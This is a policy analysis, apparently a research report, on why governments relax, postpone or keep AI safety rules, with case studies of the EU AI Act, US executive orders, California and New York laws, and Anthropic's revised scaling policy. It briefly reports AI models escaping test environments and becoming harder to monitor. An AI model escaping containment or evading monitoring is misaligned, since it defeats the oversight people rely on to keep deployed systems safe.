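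Their work also explains why a period without accidents can mislead. If the harm from a technology is rare and extreme, each month without an accident makes everyone a little more optimistic. A developer that doesn't bear the full harm may keep going on this weak evidence when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. A government that follows the evidence may therefore relax its rule in many small steps and tighten it sharply after a rare accident. A long run of relaxations is suspicious only if the government doesn't tighten the rule after similarly strong bad news.

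In their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo use a broader definition of time inconsistency that includes some kinds of learning. Under their definition, a policy can become time-inconsistent when a regulator guards against a wide range of possibilities, later rules some of them out, and then finds the policy needlessly cautious. Under the test used here, this is new information, as long as the government that announced the policy would have agreed to loosen it in those circumstances. They also describe a firm that changes how fast it scales up because it knows the regulator can't commit and hopes to influence the next rule. That firm is much closer to the developer in the release game that skips its safeguards.

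The source of new information also matters. Callander cites work with Li in which developers know more than the policymaker about possible harms. Because the developers hope to profit from AI, the policymaker has trouble getting them to reveal what they know, and more competition makes this harder. In Puller's model of pollution standards, by contrast, competition encourages firms to develop cheap ways to comply. A developer may therefore be eager to tell the government that safety is affordable but reluctant to say that its product is dangerous. If the only reassuring evidence comes from the companies a rule restrains, the government has a weak reason to relax the rule.

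Some commentators conclude that governments should learn first and regulate later. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute, compares a regulator to a company that holds a real option, the right but not the duty to invest. A regulator can keep its authority "in reserve for future use" or act now and give up the chance to act with better information. Rinehart acknowledges that companies experience this flexibility as uncertainty about the rules, and argues that existing powers, such as product recalls and consumer protection, can deal with many problems in the meantime.

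### Lobbying

The option to regulate later is valuable only if the government can still use it. Callander argues that this ability shrinks as the industry grows. A policymaker who wants to serve the public doesn't yet know the right rules for AI and has to let people use the technology to find out. But a bigger industry is a stronger interest group, and by the time the policymaker knows the right rules, the industry may be able to block them. Callander calls this a race between the policymaker and the new interest group.

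An industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver, and that number reflects more than its size. Callander says it also matters how many people work in the industry or supply it, how sympathetic the public is to it, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where they can affect elections. The cryptocurrency industry was the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections because of the enormous market value of its biggest firms.

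Besides seeking weaker rules, powerful firms may lobby for standards that favour their own technology. In Callander's account, early entrants do this to keep out competitors with a different technology, so newcomers imitate the early firms and other approaches go unexplored. In AI safety, such lobbying could leave a rule strict but useless, for instance by requiring tests that only the established kind of model can pass.

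Callander's race resembles time inconsistency in that private firms build something up between two dates, the build-up is hard to reverse, and a policymaker who foresees it has a reason to act early. But a time-inconsistent government comes to prefer relaxing a rule it could still enforce, whereas Callander's policymaker loses the ability to enforce the rule and still wants to. Relaxing the rule isn't better by the policymaker's own objective, so the fourth condition for time inconsistency fails.

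That answer assumes a policymaker who cares only about the public. Callander notes that even public-spirited politicians need votes, and some want little besides votes. If a government valued political support as much when it announced the rule as it does later, lobbying can produce time inconsistency in the full sense.

Suppose the harm is 120, and the government adds the value of political support to the benefits for society. The industry supports a government that allows release, and gives up almost nothing by doing so because its workers and customers vote anyway. If the developer has skipped the early safeguards, releasing the model without safeguards is worth −20 before counting political support, and adding safeguards late is worth 50. Support worth 80 raises the value of release to 60, so the government relaxes the rule. After subtracting the 40 spent on training, the government ends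 up with 20. If it could have committed to the rule, the developer would have prepared early and the government would have had 50.

With these numbers, the government is time-inconsistent when the support is worth between 70 and 110. Below 70 it enforces the rule. Above 110 it gains more from the support than from having a safe model, so it never wanted the rule, and the problem is an insincere announcement rather than time inconsistency.

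The test for lobbying is whether a government that the industry could neither reward nor punish would still relax the rule. If it would not, political pressure was necessary. The government may have given in because it had lost control, or because it had always been willing to trade safety for support. The second case may still be time inconsistency, but judged by an objective that few governments would admit to.

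Lobbying can combine with expectations about future policy. In a climate policy model by Kalkuhl and colleagues (2020), described by Sprinz and Tørstad, fossil fuel companies lobby over a carbon tax. Businesses foresee that the government will depart from a moderate tax, so no moderate tax can last. The government ends up with either no tax or one so high that nobody invests in fossil fuels. A government that expected AI developers to weaken any moderate rule might face a similar choice between no rule and a prohibition, although nobody seems to have modelled this.

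Opposition to a rule can also extend well beyond the firms it covers. Cory and colleagues (2021), whose study Sprinz and Tørstad also review, found that most lobbying against US climate policy came from outside the highest-emitting industries, because those industries' suppliers and customers also stood to lose. Companies that build products on a frontier model could likewise oppose a rule that might force its withdrawal, even though the rule places no duty on them.

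Investment can create defenders of a policy too. In 2023 the Dutch parliament considered abolishing a subsidy for household solar panels because panels had become cheaper. According to Sprinz and Tørstad, it kept the subsidy because many citizens had already bought panels and would have lost money. Audit firms and developers that have already paid for safeguards could likewise defend an AI safety rule. But they are few compared with Dutch households, so they would have to rely more on money and expertise than on votes.

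### International rivalry

A foreign rival can increase what a country loses by enforcing a rule, even if no domestic firm has invested anything. Suppose two countries are equally advanced in AI. Testing models before release prevents harm worth 20 at home, but the delay causes a loss of 5. If only one country tests, it also loses 25 by falling behind, and the other gains 25.

If both countries test, each loses 5. If only one stops testing, it gains 5 and the other loses 30. If both stop, each loses 20. Each country does better by stopping, whatever the other does, so both stop. A single government in charge of both countries would have kept the tests. We can therefore use Hovi and colleagues' imaginary world government to identify rivalry. If it would keep the rule and separate governments would not, the problem lies between states.

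An enforceable agreement could solve this problem. Hovi and colleagues are pessimistic, because a country that expects to break an agreement will not consent to strong enforcement. Countries therefore tend to accept strong enforcement only where they have little temptation to cheat anyway.

A rival's progress is often predictable. Suppose a country announces safety tests while it is so far ahead that a short delay would not threaten its lead. The tests cost 5 and prevent 20 of harm, so the country sincerely wants them. Years later the rival catches up, and the country drops the tests. If nobody could have expected the rival to catch up, the country changed its policy because of new information. If the government did expect it, the best plan from the start was a rule that would lapse once the rival caught up, and the government should have announced that rule.

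Governments can write such conditions into their promises. Hovi and colleagues describe how the European Union committed to cutting emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. An AI rule could similarly depend on what other countries do. If a government knew about the rival and still announced an unconditional rule, foreign competition is a poor excuse for changing the rule later.

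Rivalry and time inconsistency can also occur together. Suppose the harm is again 120, which normally makes the release rule credible, but a rival will overtake the country if the model is late, causing a further loss of 80. If the developer is unprepared, adding safeguards late leaves society with 100 − 50 − 80 = −30, and keeping the model off the market leaves it with −80. Releasing the model without safeguards leaves it with −20, so the rival gives the government a reason to relax the rule, but only because the developer is unprepared. A developer that had bought safeguards early could have released a safe model on time, leaving society with a net 50. A government that foresaw the rival would therefore have been especially keen to commit to the rule in advance.

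Looking at which developers the rule delays helps to distinguish these cases. If a duty delays every model, however well its developer has prepared, a rival's progress makes the duty more burdensome for everyone, and the problem is mainly between states. If a prepared developer would face no delay, a government that blames foreign competition for relaxing the rule is responding to its own industry's lack of preparation.

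### Causes, tests and signs

A decision may have several causes. A newly elected government might repeal a rule it had campaigned against, while citing new research and taking donations from developers. If it would have repealed the rule anyway, the research and donations may have affected the timing but don't explain the repeal. It therefore makes sense to check for preference change first, and to consider time inconsistency only if the people in power would still want the rule for developers starting afresh.

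The signs in the table are weaker evidence than the tests, because each has innocent explanations. But an outsider can look for the signs in laws, speeches and official analyses, whereas the tests depend on what a government would have done in circumstances that never arose.

| Cause | Test | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | With the same aims and knowledge, would the government announce the rule again for developers starting afresh? | It excuses finished models but keeps the rule for later ones; relief depends on what firms have built or failed to prepare |
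| Preference change | Would those in power drop the rule even if no firm had invested? | They campaigned against it; the repeal covers future models too |
| New information | Would the announcing government have written this exception in at the start? | The evidence is recent and concerns the danger, not firms' readiness; bad news leads to tightening |
| Lobbying | Would the rule survive if the industry could neither reward nor punish the government? | Officials' own analysis still supports the rule; the changes suit the most powerful firms, prepared or not |
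| International rivalry | Would a single government ruling both countries keep the rule? | The change follows a rival's progress; the government offers to keep the rule if the rival adopts it |

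## AI rules that were dropped, delayed or kept, put to the test

Governments have dropped one well-known set of AI rules, postponed another, weakened a third before it took effect and kept several on schedule. A case counts as time inconsistency only if it meets all five of these conditions: the government's aims stay the same; firms make early choices based on the policy they expect; those choices are hard to undo; relaxing the policy later serves the same aims, even without new information; and the government can't bind itself and ends up worse off. The verdicts below are this report's own, and several rely on the reasons officials gave in public.

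### Europe postpones its rules on high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act has separate timetables for two sets of duties. One set covers general-purpose models and includes the EU's frontier safety rules. The other covers "high-risk" AI systems, which are those built into regulated products such as medical devices and those used for sensitive purposes such as biometric identification. The high-risk duties are not frontier safety rules, but they show how a legislature treats an AI law as its deadline approaches.

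The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for products. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them until after technical standards or other compliance tools were ready. Companies would then have had six months to comply for sensitive uses and twelve for products, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

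A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Parliament and the member states accepted the delay but dropped the link to standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, makes the two final deadlines the new starting dates. This postpones the high-risk duties by sixteen months for sensitive uses and twelve for products. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

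Lawmakers explained in the preamble that standards, official guidance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were all late. They concluded that keeping the original date was not justified because these delays risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". Standards matter because they explain in technical detail how to meet a legal duty, and the law presumes that a company following an approved standard complies.

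The evidence supports the claim about standards. In October 2025, the two European bodies writing them announced emergency measures under which they would skip the final vote on a standard if its consultation went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The consultation on the standard for companies' quality management, one of the most important, had not yet opened. The bodies adopted that standard on 12 July 2026, four days after the date of the regulation, and it took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Under the original timetable, companies would have had to comply for ten weeks without it.

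This kind of delay is new information, so the fourth condition probably fails. The test is whether the lawmakers of 2024 would have agreed in advance to an exception for late standards, and they probably would have. The preamble attributes the delay to standards bodies and governments, and an exception for their lateness gives AI companies little reason to put off preparing.

Companies can help draft standards, and if the start date depends on those standards, they gain time by working slowly. The Commission's original proposal had this weakness, at least until its final deadlines. Fixed dates remove it, because a late standard no longer delays the rules unless lawmakers amend the Act again. The standards bodies' decision to skip a vote is also evidence that they were not stalling.

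One drawback of the fixed dates, however, is that the arrival of the quality management standard in October 2026 does not bring the duties forward. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked for fixed deadlines on the two dates that became law, which were the latest the Commission had proposed. Telecommunications companies wanted an even longer delay, while small businesses wanted to keep the link to standards. The outcome is therefore consistent with both successful lobbying and a wish for legal certainty.

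It is also unclear whether the EU's aims stayed the same. The Commission called its amendments "technical in nature" and said they would not lower protection. But they were part of a wider programme, launched in February 2025, to make Europe more competitive by cutting regulation. Voters had elected a new Parliament in June 2024, shortly after the old one approved the Act. If the new lawmakers cared more about competitiveness than their predecessors, they might have postponed the duties even if the standards had been ready.

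The Commission also didn't publish an analysis that would settle whether the delay served its aims. It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt, but it carried out no separate impact assessment, arguing that there were no alternatives worth comparing. EU guidelines call for an assessment whenever the Commission has a choice between policy options. Tying the dates to standards and fixing them in law were two such options, and lawmakers later chose between them. Without an assessment, outsiders can't easily tell whether the savings are worth the protection that people go without during the delay.

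The delay removes some of that protection for longer than sixteen months. The Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, as long as their design doesn't change significantly, so postponing the duties also exempts systems launched during the delay. A company that first sells a biometric system to private customers in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without complying, which the original dates would not have allowed. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Exempting existing products while keeping a rule for later ones is a sign of time inconsistency, but the evidence here is weak because the exemption was in the Act from the start.

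The same regulation also tightened the Act. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission had proposed giving existing image and text generators six extra months to mark their output as artificial, but lawmakers allowed only four. They also kept, in simpler form, a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to abolish. These decisions make it unlikely that lawmakers had turned against AI regulation in general. Most likely, the delay happened mainly because public bodies were unprepared, and partly because of competitiveness concerns and lobbying.

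### Europe's frontier duties stay on schedule

Lawmakers did not use the same regulation to postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026 as planned. They also widened the AI Office's authority over AI systems built on these models to cover systems made by another company in the model developer's corporate group.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose the gravest risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the office, describes its approach before August as very cooperative.

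On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Act "is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how far they had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

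A government has so far kept this rule. Developers invested enormous sums between 2024 and 2026, and the Commission's powers still took effect on time, which counts against any claim that governments always relax AI rules once developers have invested. But none of these steps took a model off the market. Unlike a request for information, a recall would deprive Europeans of a product that many of them use.

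The Commission will face a harder choice if the answers to its requests are bad. In November, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and AI researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

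That warning matters for detecting when a rule has been relaxed. The EU publishes postponements in its Official Journal with reasons, but a regulator may also relax a rule without announcing a decision, by accepting a developer's word because it lacks the means or the wish to look further. If the temptation to relax rules does arise in Europe, the first sign could be that the AI Office stops pursuing certain questions.

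The first condition appears to hold here, since the Commission's stated aims for these models have not changed. The third also holds, because developers can't recover what they spent on training. They may or may not have been counting on leniency. The last two conditions remain untested, because the Commission has not yet had to choose between a valuable model and the rule.

### A new president revokes an order he opposed

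In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it used the Defense Production Act to require companies training the most powerful models to report to the government on their training, security and safety test results. In July 2024 the Republican Party's platform promised to repeal the order, on the ground that it hindered innovation. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order that described earlier AI policies as barriers to American leadership.

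Trump's revocation of the order was a preference change. He would have revoked it even if no company had trained a model since 2023, so the first condition fails. Biden's administration, which wanted the rule, kept it until its last day in office, suggesting that it was not tempted to drop it.

The second and third conditions probably fail as well. A developer that expected the repeal could avoid some paperwork, but it had little reason to build a different model, and it could have started reporting at short notice if the order had survived. Only the last condition looks similar to time inconsistency. Biden could not bind a successor, because a president can undo a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and the result was worse by Biden's standards. But the successor was a political opponent, whereas in a time-inconsistency problem a government can't trust itself to keep to its own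 plan.

The order's revocation also supports only limited conclusions, because a change of preferences can itself be reversed within one presidency. The president who revoked the order later restricted two of Anthropic's models, asked OpenAI to stagger a release and agreed safety commitments with the industry.

### California and New York write light rules and keep them

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026.

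New York took a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 also barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to revise it the following year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the revised version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

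The revision brings the act close to California's law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks, while smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. The revision also removes the ban on releasing dangerous models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, the law now identifies large developers by annual revenue above $500 million instead of by computing power, and maximum fines fall by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York still goes further than California in other respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new state office that can write more detailed rules.

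This does not look like time inconsistency. Hochul never supported the bill as the legislature passed it, so no single government announced a rule and then reversed it. Developers had only six months between the vote and the compromise, and could not know during that time whether the bill would become law. Hochul's stated objection, that the drafting was vague, would apply equally to a developer that had prepared. The case fits a disagreement between a governor and a legislature, and perhaps lobbying, since lower fines benefit every large developer, whether or not it is ready.

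SB 53's fines are now too small to create much temptation to waive them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine, by contrast, could reach 3% of turnover, or about $2 billion on a year of revenue at that rate. Because the company would barely notice the California fine, the state would gain almost nothing by waiving it, nor would the company by betting on a waiver. SB 53 therefore meets the first condition but probably not the next three.

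The federal government has been a greater threat to these laws than changes of mind within the New York or California governments. In the summer of 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

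An executive order can't repeal a state law, though lawsuits or an act of Congress could override one. For developers, the result would be much the same as if the state had backed down, but the government that removed the rule would not be the one that announced it. California could stay consistent and still lose its law, so a state can't solve this problem by binding itself.

### Anthropic rewrites its own pledge

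Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, paired levels of capability with levels of safeguards. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would have to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

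Version 3.0 removed that promise on 24 February 2026. The company now distinguishes between what it will do regardless of what others do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a report on its models' risks, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

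Press coverage focused on competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who did not want the company to bind itself in advance. Anthropic (2026) explains the change more broadly, giving three reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could easily meet the most demanding requirements alone. On the last point it cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

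The first reason is partly new information. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The company did not use this uncertainty to avoid safeguards, and says it applied the stricter ones in doubtful cases.

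Anthropic was less surprised by the difficulty of acting alone. It writes that it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company, and that it hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed them. If so, a pledge that openly depended on government help would have described its intentions better.

To apply the five conditions, we have to put a company, Anthropic, in the government's place. Anthropic says its aims did not change, which would meet the first condition, although outsiders can't verify this. The second condition probably fails, because nobody outside the company seems to have acted in the expectation that it would go back on its pledge, as households build on a flood plain because they expect levees. Rivals kept developing their models, and would presumably have done so whatever they expected Anthropic to do.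 OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's, but they were following its example, not counting on it to abandon the policy.

The third condition holds in a sense, because Anthropic can't undo its rivals' progress. The fourth is unclear, since the company learned some things and had foreseen others. The fifth is also unclear, because the company could rewrite its pledge whenever it liked, but nobody can say whether a binding pledge would have left it better off by its own standards.

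Anthropic met its third level of safeguards in May 2025, mainly with classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. It says the cost was reasonable, and it kept those safeguards. It also promised to pause if necessary, but dropped that promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have been very expensive. This matches the release game, in which a rule holds when late safeguards cost little and is in danger when they cost a lot.

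A law that required stricter safeguards above a certain level of capability would also face the problem of ambiguous thresholds, because it would rely on the same tests. If the tests can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold, an official who wants to relax the rule can say that it hasn't, and no one can prove otherwise.

But the episode can't show that a government would abandon a comparable rule. A company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that carry on, whereas a law can make every developer in a market pause on the same terms. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. That is a reason to have a government rule, but little evidence about whether a government would keep it. A government faces a similar problem if the rivals are foreign, but that is a problem between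 states.

Nor does weakening a pledge necessarily make a company less careful, as Anthropic's later decision to postpone training its next model suggests.

### Washington turns towards safeguards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord covers the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, and the vice president presented it as a sign that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

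On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that the deadlines for internal control standards and board reviews fall in January.

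Developers had spent more than ever by the autumn of 2026, and the government asked them for more safety. This is compatible with time inconsistency, despite first appearances, because the theory doesn't predict that governments always relax rules after firms invest. In the release game, enforcement becomes more attractive when the expected harm rises or late safeguards become easier to add, and both seem to have happened. The summer's escapes from test environments would raise most people's estimate of the harm, and Anthropic's quick repair of its restricted models in June showed that at least some late safeguards were easy to add.

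New information therefore explains the turn quite well, though politics may also have contributed. The administration signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that voter surveys linked the result partly to worries about AI and data centres. An administration expecting that result had reason to show that it was acting on those worries.

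The government may also have become stricter because developers had already built data centres in the United States and could no longer threaten to put them elsewhere. The order of events fits this explanation, but nothing officials said suggests they reasoned that way. Voluntary commitments would also be an odd choice for a government taking advantage of developers' inability to move.

The accord is weak evidence against the theory because it commits companies to so little. Hiring an auditor costs a company with billions in revenue almost nothing and delays no model. The accord also creates no legal duty for the government to enforce or relax. If a company misses the December deadline and the White House does nothing, that will show that the accord was weak, which everyone knew when it was signed. Developers also had only about three months between the announcement and the deadline, which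 left little time to make irreversible choices in the expectation of leniency.

A theory that can explain both relaxation and tightening may be able to explain any outcome, so it should be possible to say what would count against it. Suppose a government announced a binding rule at least a year ahead, and an unprepared developer then finished a valuable model. Suppose also that adding safeguards would take many months and that the expected harm was moderate. If the government held the model back even though nothing bound it to do so, the theory would have failed a fair test. The American turn of 2026 was far from such a test, because the estimated harm was rising and the requests were easy to meet.

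### The cases side by side

These cases are a biased sample because the duties that became law are mostly cheap to comply with, so governments have little reason to relax them. Governments should be most tempted to relax a ban on releasing dangerous models, and both California and New York removed such a ban before it could take effect. A legislature might leave out a duty because it expects to be unable to enforce it, in which case the temptation to relax the duty would affect the law without a visible reversal. But there is no direct evidence that this happened, since the governors' stated objections concerned scope and drafting.

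Legal duties on frontier AI developers are also very recent. California's began in January 2026, the European Commission's enforcement powers began that August, and New York's duties begin in January 2027. None of these governments has yet had to decide, under a binding rule it announced well in advance, whether to keep an unprepared developer's finished model off the market. The lack of clear cases of time inconsistency so far is therefore to be expected whether or not the theory is right.

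In the table, "not tested" means the government has not yet faced the choice that would show whether the condition holds. For Anthropic, the choice is the company's.

| Case | Same aims | Firms' early choices depend on expected policy | Choices costly to undo | Relaxing serves the same aims without new information | Unable to bind itself, and worse off | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
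| EU high-risk duties, postponed | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Probably fails | Unclear | New information, with some lobbying and concern for competitiveness |
| EU duties on general-purpose models, kept | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Not tested | Not tested | Enforcement has been cheap so far |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails | Holds by Biden's aims | Preference change |
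| California's SB 53, kept | Holds | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Not tested | Little to gain from relaxing it |
| New York's RAISE Act, weakened before it began | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Unclear | Unclear | Disagreement between governor and legislature |
| Anthropic's pledge, weakened | Holds by its own account | Probably fails | Holds | Unclear | Unclear | Competition, ambiguous tests and lack of government help |
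| White House Accord, new commitments | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | New information, perhaps with electoral pressure |

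## Whether developers act on expected relaxation

A safety rule is time-inconsistent only if developers prepare less, or build different models, because they expect the government to relax it. The effect could be real but modest. In Kleit's model, a 50% chance of relief lowers a firm's early effort by a quarter.

A developer may spend little on safety for reasons unrelated to whether it expects the rule to be relaxed, so low spending doesn't show that it is acting on that expectation.

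### Following behaviour as a rule's prospects change

The most convincing evidence would be spending or hiring that changes with news about whether a rule will survive. Climate economists have run similar tests on the Waxman-Markey bill, a plan to cap American greenhouse gas emissions that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010. Traders on a prediction market bet on whether the bill would pass, and the prices gave a daily estimate of its chances. Meng combined those prices with stock returns and estimated that the law would have cut the value of listed companies by $150 billion, with the largest losses in industries that use a lot of energy.

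*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) compared the same bets with oil prices. Oil futures prices fell on days when the bill's chances improved. The largest changes in those chances came from committee meetings scheduled weeks or months ahead, so the day's oil price is unlikely to have caused those changes. Oil prices also did not respond significantly one trading day before the news.

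Researchers could copy this design for AI by measuring how many safety staff a developer hires, how much computing power it gives to testing, and how many weeks it tests a model before release. These would be better measures than share prices, which show what investors think a rule will cost, not whether a developer is preparing for it.

The rule also has to be expensive enough to affect what developers do. California's fines are so small that news about its law should change almost nothing in developers' behavior. Europe's frontier duties are a more promising test because the Commission became noticeably stricter about them in August and September 2026. A developer that had counted on leniency would have had to increase its compliance work that autumn more than one that had always expected enforcement.

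Another approach is to compare firms that would benefit from a relaxation with firms that would not. The EU postponed its duties on high-risk uses of AI but, as Forkast notes, left those on general-purpose models unchanged. Between the proposal in November 2025 and the final law in July 2026, a company selling AI for recruitment could hope for a delay, but a frontier developer could not. If compliance hiring had fallen by 30% at such companies and by 10% at frontier developers, the 20-point difference would be a rough estimate of the effect of the expected delay.

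Internal documents could show motives directly, for example if a company cut its testing budget because management put the chance of enforcement at one in five. Securities filings are less useful. American companies have to warn investors about important risks, so their lawyers list strict regulation whether or not management expects it, and companies have little reason to tell investors they are hoping for leniency. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does, but that condition concerns rivals' behavior, not expected enforcement.

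### Companies that use AI

The surveys of readiness for the EU AI Act mostly cover companies that use AI. Law firms that sell compliance advice paid for the main ones. In September 2024, according to Forkast, Deloitte Legal Germany surveyed 500 people responsible for AI decisions, and 53.8% said they had taken no measures to comply. The high-risk duties were then almost two years away, so many companies may simply have seen no need to hurry.

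Littler, a law firm that represents employers, surveyed more than 400 in-house lawyers, personnel managers and executives for its *2025 European Employer Survey Report* (2025). It published the report in the month the Commission proposed the delay, so the respondents answered before the proposal. Only 18% called their organisations very prepared. Another 20% said they were not at all prepared, the same share as in 2024, so employers had made little visible progress even though the deadline was a year closer.

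Some companies may already have expected a delay. But only eight of the 27 member states had named their AI regulators by August 2025, which would discourage even a company that was sure the law would apply on time from preparing. Companies also tend to leave such work until late. In *Global reforms are increasing workload for European employment lawyers*, a Littler partner describes a rise in inquiries over three or four months as clients began to think about the rules due in 2026.

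Littler repeated the survey in August and September 2026, just after the delay became law, and received nearly 500 responses. Irish Legal News' *Littler Survey shows European employers face uncertain outlook as AI reshapes* reports that 93% of respondents had taken at least one step to prepare for the Act, but no single step had been taken by more than half. A quarter had made someone responsible for compliance.

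In 2025, 29% said they had assigned responsibility, but Littler asked only the 80% who felt at least somewhat prepared. If none of the others had assigned anyone, the share of the whole sample was about 23%. The change from 23% to a quarter is well within sampling error, which would be five or six points even if both samples were random.

So there is no sign that employers abandoned the work once they had sixteen more months. But the survey could easily have missed a pause, because it asked what employers had ever done. A company that trained its staff in the spring and stopped everything in July would still count among the 93%.

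Accounts of individual industries are just as hard to interpret. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports relief among banks, but relief does not show that they stopped work on compliance. In *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, Sharma expects sellers of AI to keep preparing because large customers demand evidence of compliance before they buy. Sharma founded a company in the field and may have an interest in saying so. If Sharma is right, relaxing a rule does not remove all the pressure to meet it.

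None of this carries over to frontier developers. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants has to follow the supplier's instructions and assign someone to oversee the system. Unlike a frontier developer, it hasn't spent billions on a model that the government might keep off the market, and it could catch up on most of its duties in a few months.

### Frontier developers

Frontier developers have publicly done a good deal of safety work that no law required. Anthropic added stricter safeguards in May 2025, before California or New York had a frontier law and before the EU's duties applied, and it later postponed training its next model. Fear of enforcement can't explain this work, so doubts about enforcement would not stop it. For that part of a developer's effort, expected policy has only a weak effect on early choices.

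Most of this evidence comes from one company, however, and Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause suggests that developers may voluntarily adopt only the safeguards that burden them little. Adoption of the more burdensome ones, which a government would be tempted to waive, may still depend on the law.

Amodei has also asked for binding rules, but this is weaker evidence than spending money. A company that expected the government to relax a rule could still ask for it, since it gives up little by supporting a law that will never be applied. Whether the company prepares for the rule matters more, and on that point Anthropic's delay counts in its favour.

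### Other reasons to spend little on safety

A developer may neglect safety because it fears losing customers to a faster rival, thinks the danger is exaggerated, or does not know what the law requires. In June 2026, for example, Deloitte's *The AI Omnibus* noted that it was unclear what would happen if Europe's technical standards were still unfinished when the postponed duties began.

These explanations predict changes at different times and in different firms. The table sets out the predictions.

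| Reason for low spending | When spending should rise | Where the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected relaxation | After news that the rule is likely to survive | Firms covered by the rule, compared with similar firms just outside it |
| Competition | When rivals slow down or have to bear the same cost | Firms with close rivals |
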